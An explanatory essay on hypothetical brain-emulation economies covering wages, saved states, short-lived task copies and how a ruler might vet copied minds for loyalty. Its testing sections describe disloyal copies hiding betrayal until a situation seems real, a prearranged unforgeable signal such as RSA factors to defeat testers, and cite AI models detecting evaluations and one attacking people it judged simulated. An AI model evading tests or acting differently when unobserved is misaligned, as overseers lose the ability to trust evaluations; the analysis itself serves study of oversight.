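# Emulated-mind economies: saved states, short-lived task copies and loyalty

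## Brain emulations and the economy imagined for them

A brain emulation, or em, is software that reproduces the working of one particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one, but since the 1990s a handful of economists and philosophers have worked out in some detail what might follow if somebody did. In their scenarios, copies of a few tested minds do most of the work, each starting up for one short task and stopping when it is over. Part of this literature concerns wages and growth, and the rest concerns power, because a government staffed by such copies might have officials whose loyalties never shift.

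The economist Robin Hanson opened the discussion with *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an article for the magazine *Extropy*. He asked what would happen if people learned to copy brains into computers before they learned to write human-level artificial intelligence. He concluded that wages would fall and total wealth would rise, and that societies would do better to accept "uploads", or at worst tax them, than to delay or segregate them. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) applied the idea to politics, arguing that competition would favour groups of related emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is mainly about minds that far outthink people, and treats emulation as one of several routes to them. A discussion guide to the book, *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, lists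 the others as artificial intelligence, improved biological brains, brain-computer interfaces and networks of people. A later chapter of the book considers life in an economy crowded with digital workers.

By far the most detailed treatment is Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), which he revised and lengthened in 2018. It assumes that emulations are cheap and applies textbook results from physics, economics and the other social sciences to one area of life after another. Hanson aims to describe what would probably happen if people did little to prevent it, not to recommend it. The latest of the main texts, *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do whatever people can do. It argues that AGI would make it feasible to preserve a chosen set of values, and to run institutions that pursue them, for millions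 of years or longer.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

Hanson pointed out that brain emulation could be possible even if nobody works out how the brain as a whole produces thought. Researchers might still learn how each type of cell or synapse takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals on. Technicians would then take one brain apart, record the type, state and connections of every part, and connect models of those parts in the same pattern. If each model is good enough, the whole should respond to the world much as the original person did.

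Brain emulation resembles one way of moving old software to a new machine. Programmers can study the old program and rewrite it, or write an emulator that makes the new machine behave like the old one, so the program runs without anyone needing to read it. In *The Age of Em*, a recorded talk with the same title as his book, Hanson lists three technologies that brain emulation requires: cheap and fast parallel computers, scans of a particular brain in fine spatial and chemical detail, and models of every kind of brain cell. He thought all three might be ready within roughly a century.

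Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reserve the word "emulation" for a model that matches a brain's outputs by running the same internal causal process, at some chosen level of detail. They call a model that matches only the outputs a "simulation". Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent an answer. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

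An em made in this way is a black box. Hanson assumes that its owner can only turn it on or off, copy it, erase it, and run it fast or slow. Nobody can move one person's musical skill into another's head. The book allows a limited set of useful tweaks, but no redesign. Much of what follows in these scenarios comes from that restriction, because employers who cannot edit workers have to choose which workers to use and from which moments in their lives.

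Operators select brain emulations, or ems, using four operations. They can save an em by storing a complete record of it at one moment, called a saved state or checkpoint. Hanson estimates that ems could afford to do this at least every five minutes of subjective time, which is time as the em experiences it. Operators can also copy an em onto blank hardware, which results in two minds with identical memories that drift apart as their experiences differ. They can change an em's speed. A "kilo-em" runs at a thousand times human speed and experiences a year in under nine hours. Finally, they can restart a saved state as often as they like, and each restarted worker remembers nothing after the moment of saving.

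Hanson argues that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, from perhaps a million times slower than human speed to a million times faster. If so, an hour of experienced time, or run-hour, costs about the same at any speed in that range, and this cost is the natural unit for measuring an em's wage.

### Why wages fall towards the cost of hardware

In his original argument, Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who has become an em. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She has no strong feelings about having copies around, so she asks only whether the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether its earnings would cover some minimum standard of living. If legal wages are well above that minimum, the copy's life could be worth living even if it began in debt for its own hardware. She therefore agrees, and she keeps agreeing to further copies for the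 same reason until wages have dropped to the lowest level she will accept.

In an invented example, an hour of legal work sells for 100 dollars and running the emulated lawyer for that hour costs 5. A new copy then produces a surplus of 95 dollars an hour for the copy and its backers to divide, which attracts backers. Each new copy lowers the price of legal work and, Shulman adds, raises the price of computing, because it needs a computer to run on. Copying stops being profitable when an hour of legal work sells for only what it costs to run the lawyer for that hour.

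Hanson expects that once about 1,000 people have been scanned to compete for jobs, and about 1,000 useful tweaks are available, almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its supporting utilities. If that cost were 5 dollars an hour, an hour of an emulated lawyer's work would sell for no more than about 20 dollars.

The argument is hard to escape because it needs so few people willing to be copied. Even if most lawyers find mass copying repugnant and refuse, one capable lawyer who agrees can fill the market with her copies, and the others must then compete with her price. Many human and emulated lawyers lose their work while the total number of lawyers rises, with her copies making up a large share of that total.

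The argument depends on competition, however. Hanson noted in 1994 that a family of copies might control copying centrally and sell its labour well above cost to recover what it spent on training, much as software firms do. Rival originals of similar ability would undercut such a family, which is why the figure of 1,000 scans matters. Governments could also restrict copying. Hanson grants that strong global coordination could prevent the outcome, but thinks it would require surveillance that is difficult to manage. His prediction of low wages therefore applies to lightly regulated markets with many sellers, and a world with a few dominant owners of scans could look quite different.

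Labour also becomes concentrated, because copies of the best worker in a trade can fill every post in it. Hanson calls all the copies descended from one original human a clan, and expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Thin margins also favour task copies, because a worker who exists only for the job needs no paid rest.

Growth speeds up for a related reason. Factories can already make machines quickly, but extra machines are of limited use without extra people to work with them, and people take decades to raise. If factories can make workers as fast as they make machines, this limit disappears. Hanson estimates that the economy would double every few weeks, compared with roughly every fifteen years now. He bases this partly on how long factories take to reproduce their own mass and partly on the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry. Two jumps are weak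 evidence of a pattern, and the estimate relies more on the factory argument than on history.

### How real the technology is

Research is a long way from any of this. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, exist only for small animals such as the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece is about the same size, and people have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Recording a brain in action is harder still. No team has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution.

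Brain emulation research is advancing. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Work on the fruit fly has advanced fastest. In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a model of a fly's 139,255 neurons driving a simulated body that walks and grooms itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model cannot form a memory because nothing in it changes the connections between neurons. In September, the Janelia research campus, Google and partners released a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the brain and the nerve cord that carries commands to the muscles (Januszewski and Jain, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*, 2026).

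Within days hobbyists were using the map to play video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how the demonstrations worked and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". In some of them, a separately trained program produced most of the behaviour, and the wiring hardly mattered. A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength and delay or the electrical properties of the cells, so modellers have to guess or fit these.

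More careful work appeared in November. 许悦 (Xu Yue, 2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, a news report from a neuroscience conference, describes a model that links each of a digital fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it. When the researchers prompted the fly to walk left or right, the neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity patterns like those in living flies. This is evidence that wiring plus a body carries information about behaviour, but we can infer little from it about learning, which an economy of workers would need.

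*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the discussion forum LessWrong, centres its case on a gap in knowledge about how brains learn. Researchers understand the fast rules by which neurons signal fairly well, but not the slow rules by which experience reshapes connections over hours and days. Current high-resolution methods destroy the tissue, so nobody can watch the same synapses change. An emulation without the slow rules might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. Hanson's task copies commonly work for an hour, and even they would need to remember the start of that hour.

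The memo also estimates that running one human emulation at normal speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips, mostly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. At an assumed rent of two dollars per chip per hour, each hour would cost 20,000 to 80,000 dollars. Almost no lawyer's work is worth that much, so the wage argument doesn't apply until the cost falls by a factor of roughly a thousand.

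Forecasts for human brain emulation are imprecise. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short summary of the Zanichelli report, says models of animals with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. It describes a possible human project on the scale of the particle-physics laboratory CERN, in about a decade or more. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says a human emulation is probably a few decades away. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that a new Stanford project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain plans to train a model on five years of new data. Based on that description, the project is closer to simulation than to emulation, and its feasibility is disputed.

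### Which technology comes first

The economy Hanson describes in *The Age of Em* depends on emulations arriving when other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human-level ability, so that demand for emulated labour stays high for a substantial period. He based this assumption on asking AI researchers with at least twenty years' experience how far their field had come in that time. They typically said 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human level, with no sign of acceleration. At that pace, the rest would take two to four centuries.

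As of late 2026, the assumption that brain emulations would arrive before capable AI looks wrong. AI systems not based on brain scans already do skilled work in many professions, while nobody has emulated even a mouse brain. The LessWrong memo predicts AGI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten, with human emulation coming later. It estimates that even superintelligent AI would need about a year or more to produce the first human emulation, because slicing and imaging a brain is slow physical work. This undercuts the first step of the wage argument. If an AI system can do an hour of the lawyer's work for less than the hardware to run her emulation would cost, nobody has a reason to pay for the copy.

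Hanson has defended the scenario in two ways. In *When will computers be smarter than humans*, written after the language model GPT-3 had appeared, he guessed that emulations were still "a bit more likely" than language models to reach human level first, which now looks wrong. He makes a better case in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, where he argues that no single team is likely to invent AGI in one leap, so some jobs should remain for ems whenever they appear, and that his picture stays fairly relevant even if ems earn only a tenth of world income. But gradual progress in AI can also take over every job given enough time, and emulation looks decades away. Hanson (2023), in *What if Cheap Emulations?*, told a workshop of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, that the em era could begin in the next century, and he spoke at another of its events in 2026 under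 the book's title, *The Age of EM*.

### The ruler's problem

The political arguments in the literature require minds that people can save, copy and restart. They depend little on whether brain emulations arrive before other artificial minds, or on whether the minds earn most of the world's income. *AGI and Lock-in*, for example, makes its case about artificial minds in general.

It addresses what economists call the principal-agent problem. A ruler (the principal) cannot collect every tax or command every regiment in person, so must act through subordinates (the agents). The subordinates have their own aims: the tax collector wants to be rich, and the general might want to rule. The ruler also sees only part of what they do. Either problem alone would be manageable, since agents who shared the ruler's aims would not need watching, and a ruler who saw everything could punish every lapse.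 Together they force the ruler to pay for bonuses, rival agencies and inspectors, who are also agents and so raise the same problems.

Resettable subordinates seem to ease both problems. Shulman observes that all copies of one saved state begin with the same motives and loyalties, so a ruler could study some of them exhaustively, by staging situations and inspecting the running software, and then employ the rest. Ordinary officials change with experience, and a loyal lieutenant may be resentful ten years later. The ruler could instead reset each copy to the saved state after a short period of work, before its values had time to change. Shulman imagines billions of copies staffing an army, a police force and a bureaucracy this way. However, a reset only returns a copy to the aims it had when it was saved, so if the ruler misjudged those aims, every copy has the same fault and still has it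 after each reset.

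## Saved states and the testing of templates

If a ruler misjudges a saved state, every post filled from it has the same fault, so choosing one deserves far more care than appointing a single general. Testers can also take more care, because they can do things to copies that nobody could do to a human candidate. The ruler would learn a great deal about the candidate's character from good testing, but much less about rare betrayals, which a ruler with a billion identical servants has to worry about.

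### Backups, archive copies and templates

People in these scenarios keep saved states for several purposes, including backup. If an em's hardware burns, somebody restarts her latest saved state on another machine, and she loses only her memories since that save. At Hanson's rate of one save every five subjective minutes, she would lose at most five minutes of memory. A kilo-em runs at a thousand times human speed and experiences five minutes in 0.3 seconds, so her machine would write more than three backups a second.

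An archive copy is an old saved state kept as evidence of what the em knew or intended at the time. Hanson expects such copies to make some legal questions easier. For example, a court that wanted to know whether a seller was aware that her building was unsafe could restart and question the copy she saved minutes before signing the contract. That copy would never have read the buyer's complaint or spoken to a lawyer. It could still lie, since it would have the seller's own reasons for protecting her and might well guess why a court had woken it. A thought that came and went between two saves would also leave no record.

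A template is a saved state that somebody has tested and chosen as the source of working copies. Its value depends on how many copies it will supply, and an old template is as good as a new one if it still works. Frequent saving gives employers many states to choose from. An em who works the twelve-hour day that Hanson thinks likely, and saves every five minutes, produces 144 saved states a day. Her employer can choose one from a morning when she was rested and content rather than one from just after a quarrel with her manager.

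One file could serve all these purposes, but each calls for different handling. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, quotes his comparison of ems with ordinary software. Losing the last remaining copy of an em with valuable training could be very costly, while losing a single copy that split off earlier the same day usually matters little. That is a reason to keep backups in many places. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends doing so for any mind that an institution wants to preserve, and says digital error correction could keep the stored version exact for millions of years. However, storing a template in more places also gives thieves more places to steal it from.

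### How testers would vet a template

Testers can test some copies of a saved state in any way they like and employ other copies that remember none of it. Shulman's 2010 paper only sketched such tests. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman later developed a fuller procedure, using digital copies of a human as one example.

The testers start with checks that need few resources and move on to more demanding ones if the results, or what they already know about the candidate, concern them. Much of the early work is conversation. They might interview the same person many thousands of times, using a fresh copy and a different interviewer each time. No copy knows what the others have answered, so the interviewers can raise a sensitive subject in many ways and compare the replies. A candidate who was lying would have to invent the story anew in each interview and keep every version consistent.

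The interviewers also question some copies under severe stress and others when thoroughly relaxed. Testers give some copies drugs or directly change their simulated brain chemistry. A few copies live for years in various environments so that testers can see how they turn out. At the invented price of 5 dollars per run-hour from the lawyer example, a year of experience costs about 44,000 dollars for one copy and about 44 million for 1,000 copies. No government would spend that on one officer, but spread over a billion hour-long jobs, it adds less than 5 cents to each.

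Testers next place a copy in a simulation of a situation it might meet at work and watch what it does. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends staging far more high-stakes situations than low-stakes ones. A copy might notice a colleague behaving suspiciously, which it ought to report, or hold a pivotal position in a crisis. The setting is easy to fake because most ems work in virtual offices, but the people are harder to fake. Hanson thinks that intelligent artificial characters would usually cost too much in em virtual realities, so a plot with ten conspirators probably needs ten other ems to play them. Each hour of that test then uses eleven run-hours.

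Throughout the procedure, people or trained programs monitor activity in the simulated brain for signs of emotion, lying, or particular subjects coming to mind. Better tools might detect a disloyal intention directly. Such monitoring suits designed AI better than ems, because the builders of an AI system can choose a design that is easy to inspect, while Hanson's ems are largely black boxes. Hanson does allow a limited kind of mind reading, in which an em puts parts of its own brain into the same state of activation as the matching parts of another em's brain and so picks up the other's surface thoughts. This would presumably miss a plan that the candidate isn't currently thinking about.

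An argument persuasive enough to change a copy's goals may also change those of the tester who hears it. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a few testers who haven't heard the argument could raise the alarm, and the institution would then reset both the copy and the affected testers. Similarly, before telling millions of copies important news, an institution could tell a few and test whether their goals had changed.

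Vetting can also shape the template. Shulman imagines trainers who put thousands or millions of copies through different kinds of education, test them all, build the next generation from the best performers and delete the rest. He first proposes this to raise productivity, then applies it to loyalty. Selecting for loyalty is harder because trainers who keep the copies with the highest loyalty scores are also selecting for skill at passing loyalty tests. A few dozen generations could greatly increase either trait.

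Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that the interviews alone should give an excellent understanding of a person's goals. This seems right for everyday conduct, because the interviews could show how one candidate behaves in ten thousand situations, which no employer has ever seen. But a ruler mainly wants to know how the candidate will act when betrayal would really benefit them, and a copy that suspects a test may not show this. The three researchers also acknowledge that some of their methods would raise severe ethical problems with human minds. Deliberately keeping a copy under stress for a year is an obvious example.

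### Whether a mind can tell a test from reality

A disloyal copy that recognises tests can pass all of them by behaving perfectly until it is sure that an opportunity to act disloyally is real. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that the copy would typically be no more capable than the testers, so they should be able to spot and remove any clue that a scene is staged. They would then know how the copy might recognise a test, and could build tests that leave it unsure.

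Testers as able as the candidate may still fail to fool it, because it needs to notice only one clue they overlooked. But they can try again as often as they like. If one copy remarks that the coffee tastes wrong, they can correct the coffee and restart from the saved state, and the next copy won't remember the mistake. The argument from equal ability is therefore stronger for resettable minds than for people. Retrying works less well on disloyal copies, which matter most, because a disloyal copy that notices the coffee has good reason to keep quiet about it.

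The paper names some inputs that testers could not fake, including very long experiences. Twenty years of friendship with a colleague might change an official's loyalties, but simulating it takes about 175,000 run-hours for each of the two friends. Frequent resets largely remove this problem, because if no working copy runs for longer than a day, testers never need to stage more than a day of experience.

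Other inputs are hard to produce but easy to recognise. The paper's example is the factorisation of a very large number, such as RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Before her scan, an official could agree with an accomplice to act only when somebody sends her the two factors of such a number. She can check them by multiplication, but testers who cannot work them out can never put the signal into a staged scene. An ordinary password would be riskier, because she would have to know it, and the testers might get it out of one of her thousands of copies. The scheme would still be laborious for a human em, who would have to do the enormous multiplication herself because whoever controls her simulated world also controls her calculator.

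Finnveden and his co-authors propose that institutions supervise a mind whenever it meets something that testers could not have staged. They also suggest using tools that read or alter its beliefs. It is a warning sign if a mind keeps trying to work out whether it is in a test, presumably so that it can behave differently if it isn't. Testers who could edit beliefs might make a copy certain that nobody was testing it and then watch how it behaved. Such an edit goes well beyond the small tweaks that Hanson allows for ems.

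Hanson's ems agree to spend some of their time in simulations that they cannot distinguish from reality while inside. An em in an unusual situation will therefore suspect a simulation, and Hanson expects this suspicion to make ems especially loyal and reliable at such moments. The agreement matters because Hanson's ems can usually verify whom they are dealing with, and a convincing simulation would have to defeat those checks.

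Suppose a copy thinks there is a probability q that its situation is a test, and that it would gain G by betraying in reality and lose L by betraying in a test. It gains on average from betrayal only if (1 − q) × G is greater than q × L. If testers stage 999 chances to seize the palace for every real one, and the copy can't tell them apart, then q is 0.999 and the palace has to be worth more than 999 times the penalty. That would deter most plots. It might not deter a copy that is due to end within the hour and has little to lose, unless the penalty falls on something else it cares about, such as the future of its clan.

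Deterrence also makes the tests less informative. If a copy behaves well because it suspects a test, its good behaviour is no evidence of what it would do if it were certain it was not being tested. A ruler may not mind, so long as the copies are just as uncertain at work as in testing. Suspicion can also encourage bad behaviour, contrary to what Hanson expects. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that an AI model attacking real people often reasoned that those people were simulated.

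AI systems provide the only direct evidence on test recognition, and it is mixed. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the features that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, the model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's news report on the findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). But Souly's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a test setting that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use.

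These results are compatible, because suspecting a test is different from recognising one. A model that suspects a test in 96 per cent of tests and 96 per cent of real jobs cannot use its suspicion to tell the two apart, so it is in the state of doubt that *AGI and Lock-in* recommends. The premise fails only if minds can pick out the real cases. The effect of suspicion on behaviour also matters. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the model's developer judged that test awareness had shaped a choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, but published little about how the choices had changed.

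### How much a clean record proves

Suppose now that no copy can tell the tests from reality, and that a copy stays loyal in all n different staged situations where it would gain from betrayal. If the chance of betrayal in such a situation is p, the probability of this clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the largest plausible p is the one that makes this probability 5 per cent. When n is large, that value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

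A million clean tests therefore cannot rule out a betrayal rate of 3 in a million. If a billion copies each meet one such situation, up to 3,000 might betray despite the template's perfect record, though the true number may be zero. To lower that limit to one betrayal, a ruler would need three billion clean tests, or three staged temptations for every real one.

Testing can still be useful because most work offers no chance of a serious betrayal. If only one working copy in a million gets such a chance, a billion copies meet 1,000 of them, and 3,000 tests without a betrayal reduce the upper limit on expected betrayals to one. The advice to concentrate on high-stakes situations therefore makes sense. A ruler who could lose everything through one betrayal would want a much lower limit, which would require proportionally more tests.

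Engineers have met the same difficulty with software that lives depend on. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper, Butler and Finelli conclude that statistical testing cannot feasibly establish the reliability such software needs.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports an experiment in which the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students separately write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers accepted each version only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests, then ran all 27 on a million more inputs. One version failed on 9,656 of these, or nearly 1 per cent. The rule of three gives a ceiling of 1.5 per cent after 200 clean tests, so passing the acceptance test did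 not rule out a failure rate this high. A program with that failure rate passes 200 random tests about one time in seven.

The n in the formula is the number of different situations tested, not the number of runs. Identical copies given identical inputs do the same thing, so a thousand such runs provide no more evidence than one. Some emulations might include random noise in their model neurons. Repeated runs would then show how often the noise changes the decision in that one situation, but they would reveal nothing about other situations. Small variations in the situation also add little evidence. A copy that refuses a bribe of 1,000 dollars will almost certainly refuse one of 1,001, so the two refusals should not be counted as separate evidence.

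The test situations also have to resemble those the copies will meet, in roughly the same proportions. Testers can manage this for next month's work, but they can't sample the crises of thirty years from now, when the template may still be in use in a changed world. The formula also doesn't cover how a copy's values may change after vetting, as it learns on the job.

### Flaws that every copy shares

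The danger depends on how many betrayals to expect and on whether they happen together. Suppose a ruler recruits 1,000 guards separately, and each has a 1 per cent chance of joining a coup regardless of what the others do. Suppose instead that the guards are 1,000 copies of one person, with a 1 per cent chance that the template contains a trigger that would make every copy join the coup and that the plotters happen to hit it. The expected number of traitors is ten in both cases.

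The separate recruits will nearly always include a few traitors but rarely more than twenty, and the chance that all 1,000 are traitors is 1 in 10^2000. With the copies, there is a 99 per cent chance that none are traitors and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 are. If a coup needs 500 guards, there is therefore a 1 per cent chance that the copies include enough traitors, and practically no chance that the separate recruits do.

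Because copies share the same flaws, testers who find the trigger in one copy have found it in all of them, and can reject the template before anyone relies on it. Testing one human recruit, by contrast, reveals very little about the next. A ruler who uses copies therefore avoids the frequent small betrayals that ordinary governments tolerate, but accepts a small risk of a betrayal that no government could survive.

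*AGI and Lock-in* suggests giving the same decision to many systems with slightly different backgrounds and following the majority. This removes random errors but doesn't help against a trigger that all the systems share, since the majority will then be wrong too. A ruler might do better to draw the guards from several templates, made from different people, and hope that no trigger works on more than one template.

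Knight and Leveson's experiment tested a hope of this kind. Engineers had proposed running several separately written programs side by side and taking a vote, assuming that programs written independently would fail independently. The students who wrote the programs worked at two universities and were told not to discuss the project. Of the 27 programs, six never failed in a million runs, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

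They did not fail independently, however. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures at the same rate would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reworks the figures. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. About half of the faults the researchers found involved more than one program, and programs from both universities shared them. Four programmers, for example, had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. The programmers had not copied each other, but certain parts of the problem were hard, and people who struggled with them tended to go wrong in the same way.

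The experiment used one small program, and most of its programmers were students with little professional experience. Supporters of the voting method criticized it, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A recent replication is more persuasive than either side of that dispute. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding systems built on models from several companies and accepted 48 of the resulting programs. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

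Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 in a million for single programs to 131 for groups of three that decided by majority. But some groups failed on 419 inputs, because two or more members made the same mistake and outvoted any member that had the right answer.

Mistakes in geometry are evidence about loyalty only by analogy, but the analogy seems fair because people have common weaknesses of character as well as of reasoning. Templates from a dozen different people would protect a ruler against one person's private grudge, but much less against a threat or an appeal that moves almost everybody, such as an order to fire on an unarmed crowd that includes children. Copies of a single template are more likely to fail together than the students' programs, because the copies share every weakness.

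### Stolen templates

A saved state is a file, and anyone who copies the file can run the person. Hanson calls this mind theft. He expects a few ems to let anybody copy and run them, but most to fear theft, because a thief could torture the stolen copy, enslave it, expose its secrets or use training that others had paid for. He believes many defences are available. He also expects mind theft to provoke great moral outrage, and charities to take up the cause.

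Hanson and Shulman disagree about how profitable it would be to steal emulated labour. Shulman argues that the temptation would be unprecedented, because emulated labour would make up a much larger share of business costs than any software does today. Hanson replies in effect that low wages remove most of the profit from owning slaves. The answer depends on how far the price of the labour exceeds the cost of the hardware. If an hour of the emulated lawyer's work sells for 20 dollars and her hardware costs 5, a pirate can save up to 15 dollars an hour. If competition has pushed her wage down to about 5, the pirate saves almost nothing. Stealing labour would therefore be most profitable with new and unusually good templates, whose developers are still charging enough to recover their costs.

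A political opponent has a better reason than cheap labour to steal a template. Someone who wants to turn the palace guard against the ruler can practise on a stolen copy of a guard. If one argument fails, the plotter restarts the saved state and tries another. The copy doesn't remember the earlier attempts, so they don't make it suspicious. The real guard then hears for the first time a speech that the plotter has perfected over thousands of rehearsals on the same mind.

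Suppose one in a million of a plotter's possible approaches would succeed. Testers who stage a million approaches at random have a 37 per cent chance of missing every one that works. A plotter who tries three million has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If each attempt takes an hour and a run-hour costs 5 dollars, the search costs 15 million dollars, which is cheap for an army. With 1,000 stolen copies running at a thousand times human speed, the search takes three hours.

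The 3/n ceiling doesn't protect against the plotter, because it applies only to situations that come up by chance, in the same proportions as in the tests. The plotter picks a situation that works and uses it on every guard in the building. People who look after the template store could do the same without stealing anything.

Frequent resets make the plotter's task easier because a guard fresh from the template is in exactly the state the plotter rehearsed on. A guard who has been on duty for a month has memories the plotter lacks and is harder to predict, but has also moved away from the state the ruler tested. The ruler could replace the template every few weeks to make old rehearsals useless, but would then have to vet each new one.

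## Short-lived task copies and what they save

Even employers who don't care about loyalty have a reason to keep restarting workers from a template, because a copy that stops when its job is over never needs to sleep. Hanson and Shulman both expect this saving to be large enough to change how most ems work. But whatever the copy learned is lost when it stops, and in some jobs that loss outweighs the saving.

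### What makes a copy a task copy

A task copy, which Hanson calls a "spur", is a copy of an emulation made for one short job and then ended or retired. Its memories of the job don't pass to whoever does the next one, whereas a persisting worker remembers earlier jobs. Both can start from the same saved state and do the same work, so for the first hour nobody could tell them apart.

An em restored from a backup also starts from a saved state, but she returns to her old life and job, so she is a persisting worker. A retiree no longer works but goes on living, usually at a much lower speed. In his 2012 talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson suggested retiring copies to a thousandth of their working speed, because ending so often might be stressful for them and running them that slowly costs very little.

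Retiring one copy to a slow speed costs little, but the cost grows as retirees accumulate. If a new copy takes over a post every 70 minutes and each old one retires to a thousandth of its speed, the post produces 1,000 retirees in about seven weeks of non-stop work. Together they cost as much to run as the post itself. Employers could cut that cost by slowing retirees much further, but a retiree running at a millionth of human speed would experience only about half a minute a year.

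Task copies also differ in where they come from. In the simplest case, an em splits off a copy to stand in a queue at a government office and gets on with her day. Hanson also describes a plumber who remembers working only two hours a day. Each morning he splits into a thousand copies, each of which does a two-hour plumbing job. All but one then end, and the last has the other 22 hours off before splitting again the next morning. Together the copies run for 2,022 hours a day to do 2,000 hours of plumbing, or about 1.01 run-hours for each hour worked. A single plumber who worked two hours a day would need 12.

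Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) of *The Age of Em* gives the example of a surgeon who performs five operations a day, none of which depends on the day before. She sleeps for one night and her employer saves her in the morning. A copy operates until it starts to tire, finishes its current operation and stops. A fresh copy from the same morning then takes over, so one night's sleep can serve for years of surgery. However, no copy remembers the operations that earlier copies performed, and the saved memories become more out of date over time.

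### The saving from not resting

Hanson expects task copies to do most em work. They would start when the workday begins and end or retire by its close, and many of their tasks would take about an hour of subjective time. He told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that most ems would last only a few hours, while those that continued would have a useful career of perhaps a subjective century. Shared virtual spaces would hide task copies by default, and other ems would see them only if they asked to.

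He estimates that the saving is a factor of two or three. Rest alone could account for this, because someone who works 12 hours in every 24 has to run for two hours per hour of work, and someone who works eight has to run for three.

An invented example gives a more careful estimate. A persisting worker with a 12-hour workday uses 2.0 run-hours per hour worked. A task copy that does a one-hour job, plus ten minutes of briefing and reporting, runs for 70 minutes and so uses about 1.17 run-hours. The employer saves 0.83 run-hours on the job, for which the persisting worker would use about 1.7 times as many run-hours as the task copy.

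Task copies save a little more because they can end when a persisting worker would need a break. According to the book's figures, which Slate Star Codex quotes, mental performance falls by about 0.1 per cent for each minute of work and recovers by 1 per cent for each minute of rest. An hour's work therefore lowers performance by 6 per cent and takes six minutes to recover from. People need to spend roughly a tenth of the workday on breaks, at intervals of not much more than an hour or two, and Hanson infers that employers will design many em tasks to last about an hour. If the persisting worker's 12 hours include her breaks, she works for about 10.8 of them and uses 2.2 run-hours per hour of work, which raises the saving from 1.7 times to 1.9.

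### Starting every job from the best hour

Shulman wants to use workers at their most productive as well as keep them from resting. In his procedure, an employer regularly saves a worker's state and finds out which saved state is the most productive. For each short job, the employer starts a copy from that state and deletes it as soon as the job is done, which frees the computer for another copy from the same state. If a job needs background that the peak state lacks, or takes longer than the peak lasts, a copy first learns the background. The employer then saves that copy's state and starts further copies from it to do short pieces of the job.

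An employer looking for the best of a day's 144 saved states would need to test each one more than once, because the top scorer on a single test job may just have been lucky. Ten test jobs for each state would take about 1,700 run-hours. Spread over a million later jobs, that adds about six seconds to each, so thorough testing is practical for an employer with enough work. But the best state for proofreading may not be the best one for negotiating, so each kind of work would need its own search.

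Suppose the search finds a state that is 1.5 times as productive as the worker's average hour. In the earlier example, each 70-minute run then produces an hour and a half of ordinary work, which is 0.78 run-hours per hour of work. The persisting worker needs about 2.6 times as many run-hours for the same work. Shulman says the procedure might multiply productivity "severalfold" for tasks that take less than about an hour. With these numbers, the gain reaches nearly fourfold only if the persisting worker works eight hours a day instead of 12. His claim is therefore possible, but it depends on a shorter workday than Hanson expects, or on a very large gap between a person's best hour and an average one.

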